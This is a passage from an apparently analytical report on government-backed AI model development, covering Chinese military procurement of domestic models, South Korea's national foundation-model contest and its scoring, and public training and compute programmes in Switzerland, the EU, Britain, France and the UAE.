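Some of this help comes with pressure to use Chinese chips, because officials want to be ready for further American sanctions. The supercomputing centre's director, quoted by SHINE, called its platform "fully localized from hardware and software to development tools and applications". Engineers who serve models on Huawei's Ascend chips use a separate version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that this version has only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, so companies that switch may need to do extra work on every new model before it runs well.

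Even the Shanghai AI Laboratory probably still relies on Nvidia chips. *Towards AI4S 2.0*, its announcement of Intern-S1-Pro, claims that the lab validated a complete chain up to a "domestic computing power base", but this doesn't establish how much of the training ran on Chinese chips. The training software for Intern-S1 included FlashAttention-3, a program written for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The Chinese state may therefore still need foreign chips to train its models, even though it wants to replace them.

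### What the military buys

Procurement, the other main form of support, is easiest to study in the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian technology into defence.

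The researchers searched public notices for keywords, used language models to sort the notices and extract the winners and prices, and checked a subset by hand. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. They looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, and recorded which organisations described themselves as state-owned.

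State-owned companies won the most money, $242.9 million. China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. Firms that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state companies or research institutions, but their contracts averaged $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state companies. iFlytek Digital, which is closely tied to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, was the only one of these firms to win at least 20.

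All three groups won just over 60% of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, which suggests that newcomers now have a fair chance. However, the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so a private firm that regularly came fifth would not appear in them. The market appears to be growing. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (McFaul and colleagues put it at 16%, apparently by mistake).

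The 2,090 notices that included a price add up to $535.5 million, barely more than the estimated cost of training Grok 4 once. Much of that can't have been spent on language models, because the study counts drones, virtual-reality systems and logistics software as AI. An average contract with a state company would pay for training a very small model at best. These notices therefore show the military buying many modest systems, with no sign that it was paying anyone to build a frontier model.

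They couldn't rule it out either. The study covers no classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent the PLA's purchases as a whole. Firms may not fully disclose their ownership, and award notices contain less detail about the technology than the requests that precede them. In a later study of thousands of such requests, described in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, CSET researchers found that the PLA had sought drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions autonomously, but the requests don't show whether it ever received them.

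The first study also ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, so learning what the military did with such models requires later evidence.

### Company models on military networks

The military soon began asking for the companies' models by name. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents in 2025 and found several purchasing documents that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The quality of those analyses is harder to judge than their speed.

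Two committees of the US House of Representatives published more detail in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the procurement records they cited:

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that staff could adapt on an office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek |
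| May 2026 | Models for writing software and making AI agents, on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber training range | DeepSeek |

The committees' Republican chairmen want wider restrictions on Chinese models, which gives them a reason to present the evidence in the strongest terms. But the requests are specific and fit what Reuters had found independently a year earlier. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

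We can learn very little about DeepSeek the company from a PLA request for its models, because an officer can have the weights installed on an isolated network without the developer knowing. Airbnb similarly runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers and says it has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. If Moonshot objected to autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did, it would have no contract in which to prohibit them, and the PLA could keep using its copy of the model.

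Military researchers have also used American models, even though they can't download them. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The researchers distilled the American models, using their output to train small Chinese ones. In one case, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside Chinese military networks.

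GPT-3.5 was an old model by then, and a small model trained on its summaries would be far behind the frontier, but it may still be good enough for a narrow job on a closed network. The unit solved the same problem that led the Pentagon to ask for Claude on classified systems, without the supplier's cooperation.

### Are the companies arms of the state?

People who see the companies as instruments of Beijing can point out that state investors own shares in some of them, officials influence which chips they buy, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. The House committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the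 visitors discussed.

Beijing has also begun to treat open models as a tool of foreign policy. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-sponsored AI organisation based in Shanghai, which is meant to spread Chinese AI abroad. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that a state that can spread these models can also restrict access to them. This isn't just theoretical, because China's standards body has started drafting rules on how developers release open models, although the rules could restrict only future releases.

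Others argue that the leading companies grew largely without the state. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund that paid for its own Nvidia chips, and Alibaba can fund model training from its own revenue. Shanghai's subsidy programme is worth 1 billion yuan, while one local model company, StepFun, raised 5 billion yuan in a single funding round, though such rounds can include state investors. *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* reports that Xia Lixue, who runs the Shanghai start-up Infinigence AI, attributed his company's growth less to individual subsidies than to being close to computing power, suppliers and engineers. But the government backs the cluster where he found them, so he is partly crediting another form of state support.

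The Trump administration has accused Moonshot of distilling American competitors' models to build Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July 2026. Moonshot denies this and attributes the model to its own innovations. Global Times' *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* (2026) reports the company's claim that K3 performs close to the leading closed models. If the accusation is true, some of the help in building K3 came from American competitors rather than the Chinese state.

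The two views conflict less than they appear to, because one is mainly about who built the models and the other about who can give the builders orders. I think the evidence points to the companies as the main builders. The sums Shanghai has published are small compared with the cost of frontier AI, and the best state laboratory now starts from Zhipu's weights, which would be odd if Zhipu were simply carrying out the state's research. Beijing is nonetheless in a strong position to give the companies orders, through its legal powers, shareholdings and influence over the supply of chips. It has hardly needed to use these to get models for its army, because the companies were giving the weights away.

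## What has South Korea's national model contest produced?

South Korea lends public chips to companies that compete to train a national model, and it drops the weakest teams at each stage. In a little over a year, the contest has produced several large models, one of which the government ranks above every other model from outside the United States and China. But in August 2026 the science ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, the startup that made that model.

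### Fifteen applicants and five places

The ministry launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project, known in Korea as Dokpamo, in June 2025. 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* reports that the original target was 95% of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, says the project always had a moving target.

Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research* reports that 15 groups applied, ten reached the presentation stage and five won places. The winners were Naver, which runs the country's main search portal; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; NC AI, which came out of a games company; Upstage, a startup; and LG's AI laboratory. Each leads a consortium. ETRI, a government research institute, joined NC AI's consortium and began work on a model of about 100 billion parameters. The state's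 main role is to run the contest, though it also supplies data.

The ministry provided around 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half, according to The Korea Times. These figures are probably per team, because Ryu later spoke of giving out 1,000 chips "each". In 90 days, 1,000 B200s can do about a third of the computation used to train GPT-4, so a team that wants to approach the frontier has to find many more chips elsewhere.

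### Why Naver lost its place

In January 2026 the ministry dropped two of the five teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud, though it had planned to drop only one. LG came first. Naver's exit surprised many in the industry, who had thought its model good enough. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that Ryu said Naver had failed the project's "sovereignty" requirement, and that the reason was the weights of an encoder. An encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture or a recording into numbers the language model can work with. Critics had accused Naver of using a Chinese model, according to Seoul Shinmun's *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다* (2026).

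The Investor says the project aims to produce models "trained from scratch". That phrase could mean several things, because a developer can borrow another model's architecture, tokenizer, code or weights.

The architecture is the network's design, including how many layers it has and how they connect. Researchers publish their designs, and nearly all large language models use variations on the same one. A borrowed design contains no learned knowledge, and its inventor can't withdraw it. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. One made mainly for English may split Korean words into more pieces than necessary, which makes Korean text slower and more expensive to process. A Korean team therefore has a practical reason to make its own. But making a tokenizer takes very little computing power and doesn't show that a team can train a large model.

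Code includes the optimizer, which adjusts the weights after each error, and the kernels, short programs that carry out particular operations on a chip. A team that writes its own code may train faster or adapt more easily to Korean chips. But few developers write all their software themselves, and a rule requiring it would probably leave the contest with no entrants.

Borrowing weights is more serious because the team skips some of the pretraining that a builder must be able to do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory openly borrowed weights for Atria Dawn.

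Naver's case was less clear-cut, because the objection concerned an encoder rather than the language model itself. An encoder is usually a small part of the whole, and a foreign company can't take back weights it has already published. But Naver would have needed a foreign developer again for a better encoder the next year, and it couldn't be sure what data the encoder had been trained on. The ministry's strictness makes more sense if the contest is meant to find out whether Korean companies can build every part of a model than if the country mainly wants a good model that nobody can switch off.

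A Korean team could satisfy even a strict rule about weights by starting with random weights and distilling a foreign model into them. The team would have trained every weight itself, but much of the model's knowledge would have come from abroad, and comparing the two models' weights would not necessarily reveal this.

The ministry then announced a revival round to fill the empty place. Naver and NC AI declined to enter, as did Kakao, a large internet company that had missed the original shortlist, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). An official at another startup told the newspaper that the programme had come to look like "a contest of mutual accusations".

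Motif took the place. OhmyNews reports that Motif developed its own architecture, tokenizer, optimizer and kernels, so it has a strong claim to independence under almost any of these definitions.

### How the ministry scored the August round

Four teams submitted models in the summer. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion, up from 519 billion in its predecessor. Upstage entered Solar Open2, which can take in up to a million tokens at once, and Motif entered Motif 3.

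The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of experts and 25 for the experience of users. The teams averaged 22.5, 28.8 and 17.6 points respectively. It published only limited results on 18 August, then released the best score in each part two days later. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the breakdown:

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of the four teams | Best score |
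|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Tests by a Korean public agency, the NIA | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI startups, as professional users | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

The ministry chose 200 members of the public at random, with quotas for age and sex, and 185 of them took part. Experts from industry, universities and research institutes scored each team's technology, results and likely effect on the wider economy, and checked that it met a minimum standard of independence.

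Upstage advanced without coming first in any part. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) gives totals of 70.6 for SK Telecom and 69.9 for Upstage, with LG third. The averages imply that Motif scored between 65 and 67.4, so it lost narrowly.

Benchmarks carried the most points, but the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on them, compared with 5 in the user evaluation and 2.4 in the expert evaluation. The users therefore had more influence on the result than their 25 points suggest. Ryu explained that Motif had shown outstanding technology but had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and practical application.

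The ministry had reason to care whether people used the models, because a national model that nobody uses achieves little. Upstage had tested its model with the internet portal Daum and the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI, and SK Telecom had put its own into large commercial services. But a small company with an excellent new model is less likely to have a portal or phone network to put it in. User scores also depend on the interface and tools around a model. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, proposed recording exactly which version and system people had tested so that others could repeat the evaluation.

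Motif accepted the result but filed an objection nine days later, while ruling out a return for the third round (유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). In response to the wider criticism, the ministry said it had agreed on the criteria with all four teams beforehand (Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*). By 11 September, the ministry had dismissed Motif's objection.

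Academics disagreed about how to improve the scoring. 서's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (2026) quotes Choi Byoung-ho of Korea University, who thinks global benchmarks alone are a poor test of whether a model suits Korean factories, language and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted to use an outside index only as a pass mark or for 20–30% of the total, since otherwise the national budget would be spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The August round had already limited the Artificial Analysis index to 25%. Lee also wanted evaluators to measure usability with repeatable figures, such as response time and running cost, instead of what he called a vote on impressions. This criticism fits the August round better than his first, because 25 points depended on the opinions of 234 people.

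### Did the gap to the best models narrow?

The ministry's most quoted claim is that the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world fell from 19 points to 16 on the Artificial Analysis index. 이, of the news agency Newspim, reports the scores behind this claim. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51 and the best Korean model scored 32. By August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 63 and the best Korean model had 47.

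The subtraction is correct, but the ministry's published comparison omits the version of the index used on each date. It isn't clear whether Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests between January and August. If it did, a point wouldn't measure the same thing on both dates, and the fall from 19 to 16 would mean little.

The 47 also belongs to Motif 3. The ministry announced the narrower gap on the same day that it eliminated the team responsible for it. It did not publish index scores for the other three, but the breakdown makes it possible to estimate them. Motif's 47.4 on the index, scaled to a maximum of 25, gives 11.85, which rounds to the 11.9 it received. If the ministry scaled the other scores in the same way, the remaining calculation is short:

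**combined index score of the remaining teams = 4 × (9.48 ÷ 0.25) − 47.4 ≈ 104**

That is an average of about 35 points, 28 behind Claude Opus 5. The January figure was for the best Korean model, so a fair comparison needs the best of the three remaining teams. All four teams scored at least 31, so the best remaining team could have scored at most about 42, if the other two scored exactly 31. It therefore trailed Claude Opus 5 by at least 21 points, slightly more than the gap in January, and the gap may well have been larger. As a share of the leader's score, the best Korean result may have improved a little, from 63% to at most 67%, though that comparison also depends on the version of the index.

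None of the four was near the original target, at least on this measure. In August, 95% of the leading score would have been about 60 points, and Motif, the closest, was 13 points short.

The ministry's claims about international rank are better supported. It ranked Korea third in the world, behind the United States and China, and said all four Korean models were ahead of the main European and Canadian ones. If all four are ahead, Korea would still be third without Motif. Motif 3 ranked sixth among open-weight models and tenth overall, but the overall list counts only each company's best model, so more than nine models may have scored higher.

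### Three countries on a list

The ministry also pointed out that Epoch AI had included all four models in its list of notable AI models, and that only the United States, China and South Korea had any on the list for 2026. South Korea had five notable models in all of 2025, so four from a single public contest is a good result.

But the statement describes Epoch AI's list as of August, when Epoch was still adding to it, and notable models aren't necessarily frontier models. Britain, France and Canada each had one notable model in 2025, so one late entry could raise the count from three countries to four. The statement is good evidence that Korean companies are training large models that outsiders take seriously, but it doesn't establish that only three countries can do so.

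### The third round

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are competing for two final places. The third round began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January, with a result due in mid-February, according to ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다* (2026). In October the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the three teams.

LG, which had come last of the four on benchmarks, opened free access to an improved model, K-EXAONE 2.5, in November. LG says eight weeks of further training raised the model's overall performance on 24 measures by more than 70%. On one test of office automation, its score rose from 16.9 to 74.6. The model beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three of four tests of agent work, mostly by a point or two, but lost to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on three of the four.

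LG ran these tests itself, and V4.1 Flash is DeepSeek's lighter model, not its best. The new version supports only Korean and English, whereas K-EXAONE 2.0 supported ten languages. Still, improving a model this much in two months shows that LG has learned something about post-training, even if the true gain is smaller than the published one. LG aims to finish a model with frontier-level performance by January.

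### A much larger programme

By the time of the August results, the ministry was already reviewing whether the contest could reach its target. The review began after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the companies and experts the ministry consulted said that dividing chips among several teams would not be enough to keep pace. In September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the final evaluation. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the contest would continue and that Korea "must also pursue frontier AI at the same time", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

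The new programme is separate from the contest and far larger. The ministry's proposal came to about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), and 조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*, describes how it would spend the money. Nearly all the rest of the budget after chips goes on data, with a small sum for people:

| Item | Budget (won) | What it should buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.85 trillion | 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin class |
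| Training data | 800 billion | About a trillion high-quality tokens |
| Researchers | 25 billion | 20 leading researchers from abroad |

The chip budget is about $290,000 per chip, about eight times the estimated hardware cost per chip of xAI's Colossus. Vera Rubin chips are newer and faster, but the money probably also covers servers, networks or buildings. The researchers would cost over $900,000 each, which suggests the ministry knows what AI companies pay. A trillion tokens is about a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, so the data can only supplement other sources.

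On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, close to what the ministry had requested. 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that the money is to start work on an independent model of the highest global standard.

The government intends to invest this money in return for a stake in whoever builds the model, not simply to lend computers, and wants private investors to match the amount. In October it hadn't decided who would build it, whether to set up a special company or whether to allow foreign investment. Ryu wants to admit companies that weren't in the contest, including startups, so Motif could apply. The two finalists may get some form of priority.

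In 안's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (2026), Ryu calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thinks about 5 trillion won of public money, with as much again from investors, could produce something close to China's best open models. The two sums total about $7.5 billion, less than Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend on research computing in 2025 alone. ETNews's *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편* (2026) reports a more ambitious aim, to surpass the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba.

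Some experts doubt that Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told The Korea Times (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026) that companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model once it existed, leaving the contest's winners with few customers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University thought upgrading an existing model might be faster than starting again. Bae responds that many industries need something cheaper, faster or more specialised than a frontier model. That is a good reason to support smaller models, but the contest originally promised 95% of frontier performance, and the teams spent their own money on that basis.

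The change has made the companies uneasy. The government originally planned to give each of the two finalists 1,000 chips. Officials suggested at a briefing on 2 October that this support might change, but said that night it would go ahead as planned. Ryu pointed out that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support. A startup in the contest told 세계일보 that the companies bear all the risk when policy shifts like this.

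Korean companies may need customers as much as chips. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants public bodies to buy domestic AI services instead of developing their own chatbots, so that startups have a sales record to show later customers. The government has begun something similar, a 250 billion won service that will offer the whole population a chatbot and agents based on Korean models. In August it chose three consortia to run the service, led by the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which had not made the contest's first shortlist.

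## What have Europe, the Gulf states, India and Japan built with public money?

Public institutions in Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have trained large language models from scratch. Neither country's models seem to match the best ones, and the Swiss team isn't trying to. Most other governments in Europe and Asia lend or subsidise computers, and the largest sums they mention are for machines that nobody has built yet.

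### Switzerland trains its own model

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on the centre's supercomputer, Alps, using computing time granted by the centre (*Apertus* (2025)).

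Even a computing centre that has served physicists for decades has a lot to learn before it can train a large language model. Many scientific users run separate jobs, and if one fails the others carry on. In a large training run, thousands of chips must exchange corrections after every step, so one slow disk or unreliable cable can hold them all up. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the Apertus engineers cleared storage bottlenecks and stabilised the network between the chips. Although the project was public, it needed help from its American suppliers. Engineers from Nvidia, which makes the GH200 chips it used, and from the computer maker HPE are among the paper's co-authors.

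The developers trained the larger model on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of the estimate for GPT-4. A thousand B200 chips could do that much computation in less than three months.

Apertus is unusually open. Its developers published the training data and code along with the weights. They excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even from data collected before the opt-out. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave the developers' public summary of the training data 92.9% for transparency, the highest score among the summaries it compared.

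This openness reduces performance somewhat. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, as saying that a truly open-source developer has to do without some data and that the model's general abilities suffer. In the Apertus team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi, who works with the model at the Ticino company Artificialy, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at release.

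Few independent scores exist for Apertus 70B Instruct. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* gives the model no score on version 5.0 of the company's index and notes that it has no public API for testing it. *Apertus 70B Instruct*, on the price-comparison site CloudPrice, ranks it 223rd with a score of 7.7, which appears to come from an older version of the index.

The canton of Ticino translates official documents with Apertus. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages and can't easily send them to a foreign company. Apertus's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments. AI Singapore chose Apertus as a base for some of its South-East Asian language models. But the Zurich agency Liip, which tested Apertus for a service that answers citizens' questions, hasn't used it for clients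 because the model's answers stray too often from the documents it is given.

Apertus 1.5, an update of the first model, followed on 24 July 2026. It can take in images and sound, and is better at following instructions and using tools. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). Version 2.0 is due in 2027. Apertus already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing capacity, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that not everyone agrees with this use. A much larger successor would have to take computing time from other scientists or wait for a new machine.

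### The European Union spreads its chips thinly

The EU has more computers than Switzerland but divides them among more projects. It usually allocates time on them in GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

OpenEuroLLM, the EU's best-known language-model project, received just over 10 million hours on four supercomputers (LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5) in December 2025 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, and AMD Silo AI co-leads it (OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps*, 2026). The budget, which has to pay for research at all 20, is €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. That is less than a tenth of the estimated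 cost of Grok 4's training run.

In its first year the consortium trained test models of two billion parameters, some of them on four trillion tokens, to find the best mix of languages. A model trained on too little Estonian writes it badly, but every extra Estonian text takes the place of something else. The researchers compared small models trained on different mixes and planned to use the best mix for larger ones. This is sound practice because it costs much less than testing the mixes on a large model. Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* reported in March 2026 that the next release would have eight billion parameters and that the project would need more computing power than it had secured.

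A separate European team has got further, releasing a 22-billion-parameter model in February 2026 along with its multilingual web data and training code (*EuroLLM-22B* (2026)). The model is still less than a third of the size of Apertus.

The EU is attempting something larger through a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, asked for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks. On 19 June the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, and heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that the Italian AI company Domyn leads it. The model is to be open and to cover all 24 official EU languages.

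The prize is computing time, which The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* puts at up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year. If we assume EuroHPC has 60,000 chips about as fast as the H100, that share is 1,500 chips. At 40% utilisation, they could do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, close to the estimate for training GPT-4. They would need about 26 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

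The 400-billion-parameter threshold is also less demanding than it seems. The European Commission calls it "a scale associated with the world's most advanced AI systems", but the rules encourage designs in which only some of the parameters are active, and these take much less computation to train. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, would need only 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than a third of what Apertus took. EUROPA can therefore meet the size requirement with the computing power it has won, but beating the state of the art will be much harder. As the prize lasts a year, the finished model is unlikely to appear before the middle of 2027.

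### The gigafactories are late

Europe already has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that offer computing time and advice to small companies, and 13 smaller branches (EuroHPC JU, 2026). To address the shortage of chips, the Commission plans to add much larger "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes plans for up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000.

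Each of the larger sites would have about as many chips as Solstice, the biggest machine planned for the US Energy Department's laboratories. The programme would be the first public one in Europe to give a developer enough computing power to train a frontier model, at least by 2025 standards.

Private consortia will build and operate the sites, which EuroHPC won't own. EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time from the consortia (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). The states are promising to be large, reliable customers so that investors will risk their own money. This spares taxpayers most of the cost, but the consortia will presumably want to sell the remaining time to whoever pays best, which may well be an American company.

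Up to €10 billion of the advertised €30 billion is to come from the EU and national governments, and the rest from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Open Future found that the only firm EU commitment was about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Anything more from the EU depends on its next long-term budget. The firm public money therefore comes to about €2 billion at most, a fifteenth of the total.

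The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The European Commission had planned to open the call in the first quarter of 2026, but it opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November, which later became 3 December. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the call's two parts to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The Commission had expected to choose the winners by early 2027 and start construction that year, but early 2027 now looks optimistic for the delayed part.

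Most of the chips will probably be American. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced by CDE Almería, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the consortia can get hardware. This is less of a weakness than relying on an American company's online model, because chips already in a European data centre would keep working if relations with the US worsened. But Europe would still need the US government's goodwill to get the next generation of chips, and a gigafactory with old chips stops serving its purpose within a few years.

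### Britain backs many small bets

Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is already running. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if they ran continuously. A company supported by the government's Sovereign AI Unit can get up to one million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. At 40% utilisation, a million hours provides about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifteenth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

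Demand far exceeds supply. In its first three months the unit received more than 200 applications for over 67 million hours of computing time (Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026)). Meeting these requests would take all of Isambard-AI well over a year, and universities want time on it too. In June 2026 the unit doubled the computing time available to the startups it supports. Even a company granted all 67 million hours would have had little more than a quarter of the hours estimated for Grok 4.

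The unit has so far preferred to support a variety of projects. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes Prima Mente, which builds models of biology for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and Doubleword, which uses Isambard-AI to run models cheaply rather than to train them. Before the fund's formal launch, the unit had given computing time to a Cambridge model of materials and £8 million to OpenBind, a dataset for drug discovery (TechRound). These seem like good uses of a public computer, and a million hours can support a lot of research in biology.

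They don't bring Britain much closer to a general-purpose frontier model. Lumen Sovereign, the model Cosine plans to train on Isambard-AI, is the most direct attempt at one. If Cosine gets only the standard allowance, it couldn't pretrain anything near the frontier from scratch, but it could do a lot of post-training on an existing open-weight model.

### France's defence ministry relies on Mistral

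The French armed forces have decided to use Mistral AI, a French company that already trains large models from scratch. AMIAD, the AI agency of the Ministry of the Armed Forces, signed a first memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, which the ministry announced as a "strategic rapprochement". A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition. It sets the terms on which the ministry can place orders, but it's unclear how much the ministry has ordered or paid.

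*France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the agreement gives the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service access to Mistral's models, software and services. The models are to run on France's own infrastructure.

AMIAD buys licences and also does joint research with Mistral AI. Mistral AI's *Advancing defense research with cutting-edge AI technology* (2026) describes work on robotics, on models that handle images as well as text, and on "embedded" systems, which run inside a piece of equipment. A drone that loses its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, so it needs one small enough to run on board. General-purpose AI companies have less reason to work on this, and the ministry can contribute people who know what the equipment has to do.

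The ministry therefore both buys and adapts models, much like the Pentagon. The public investment bank Bpifrance also owns a stake in Mistral. None of this created a new model builder, because Mistral was training models well before AMIAD became a customer, but military orders may help keep it French and in business. Mistral has also published the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep using those if the two fell out, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did.

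### The Emirates move from tuning to training

The United Arab Emirates began funding large AI models earlier than most governments. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models in the world. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between a sixth and a fifth of the estimated total for GPT-4. The institute's next models were much smaller. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, had at most 34 billion.

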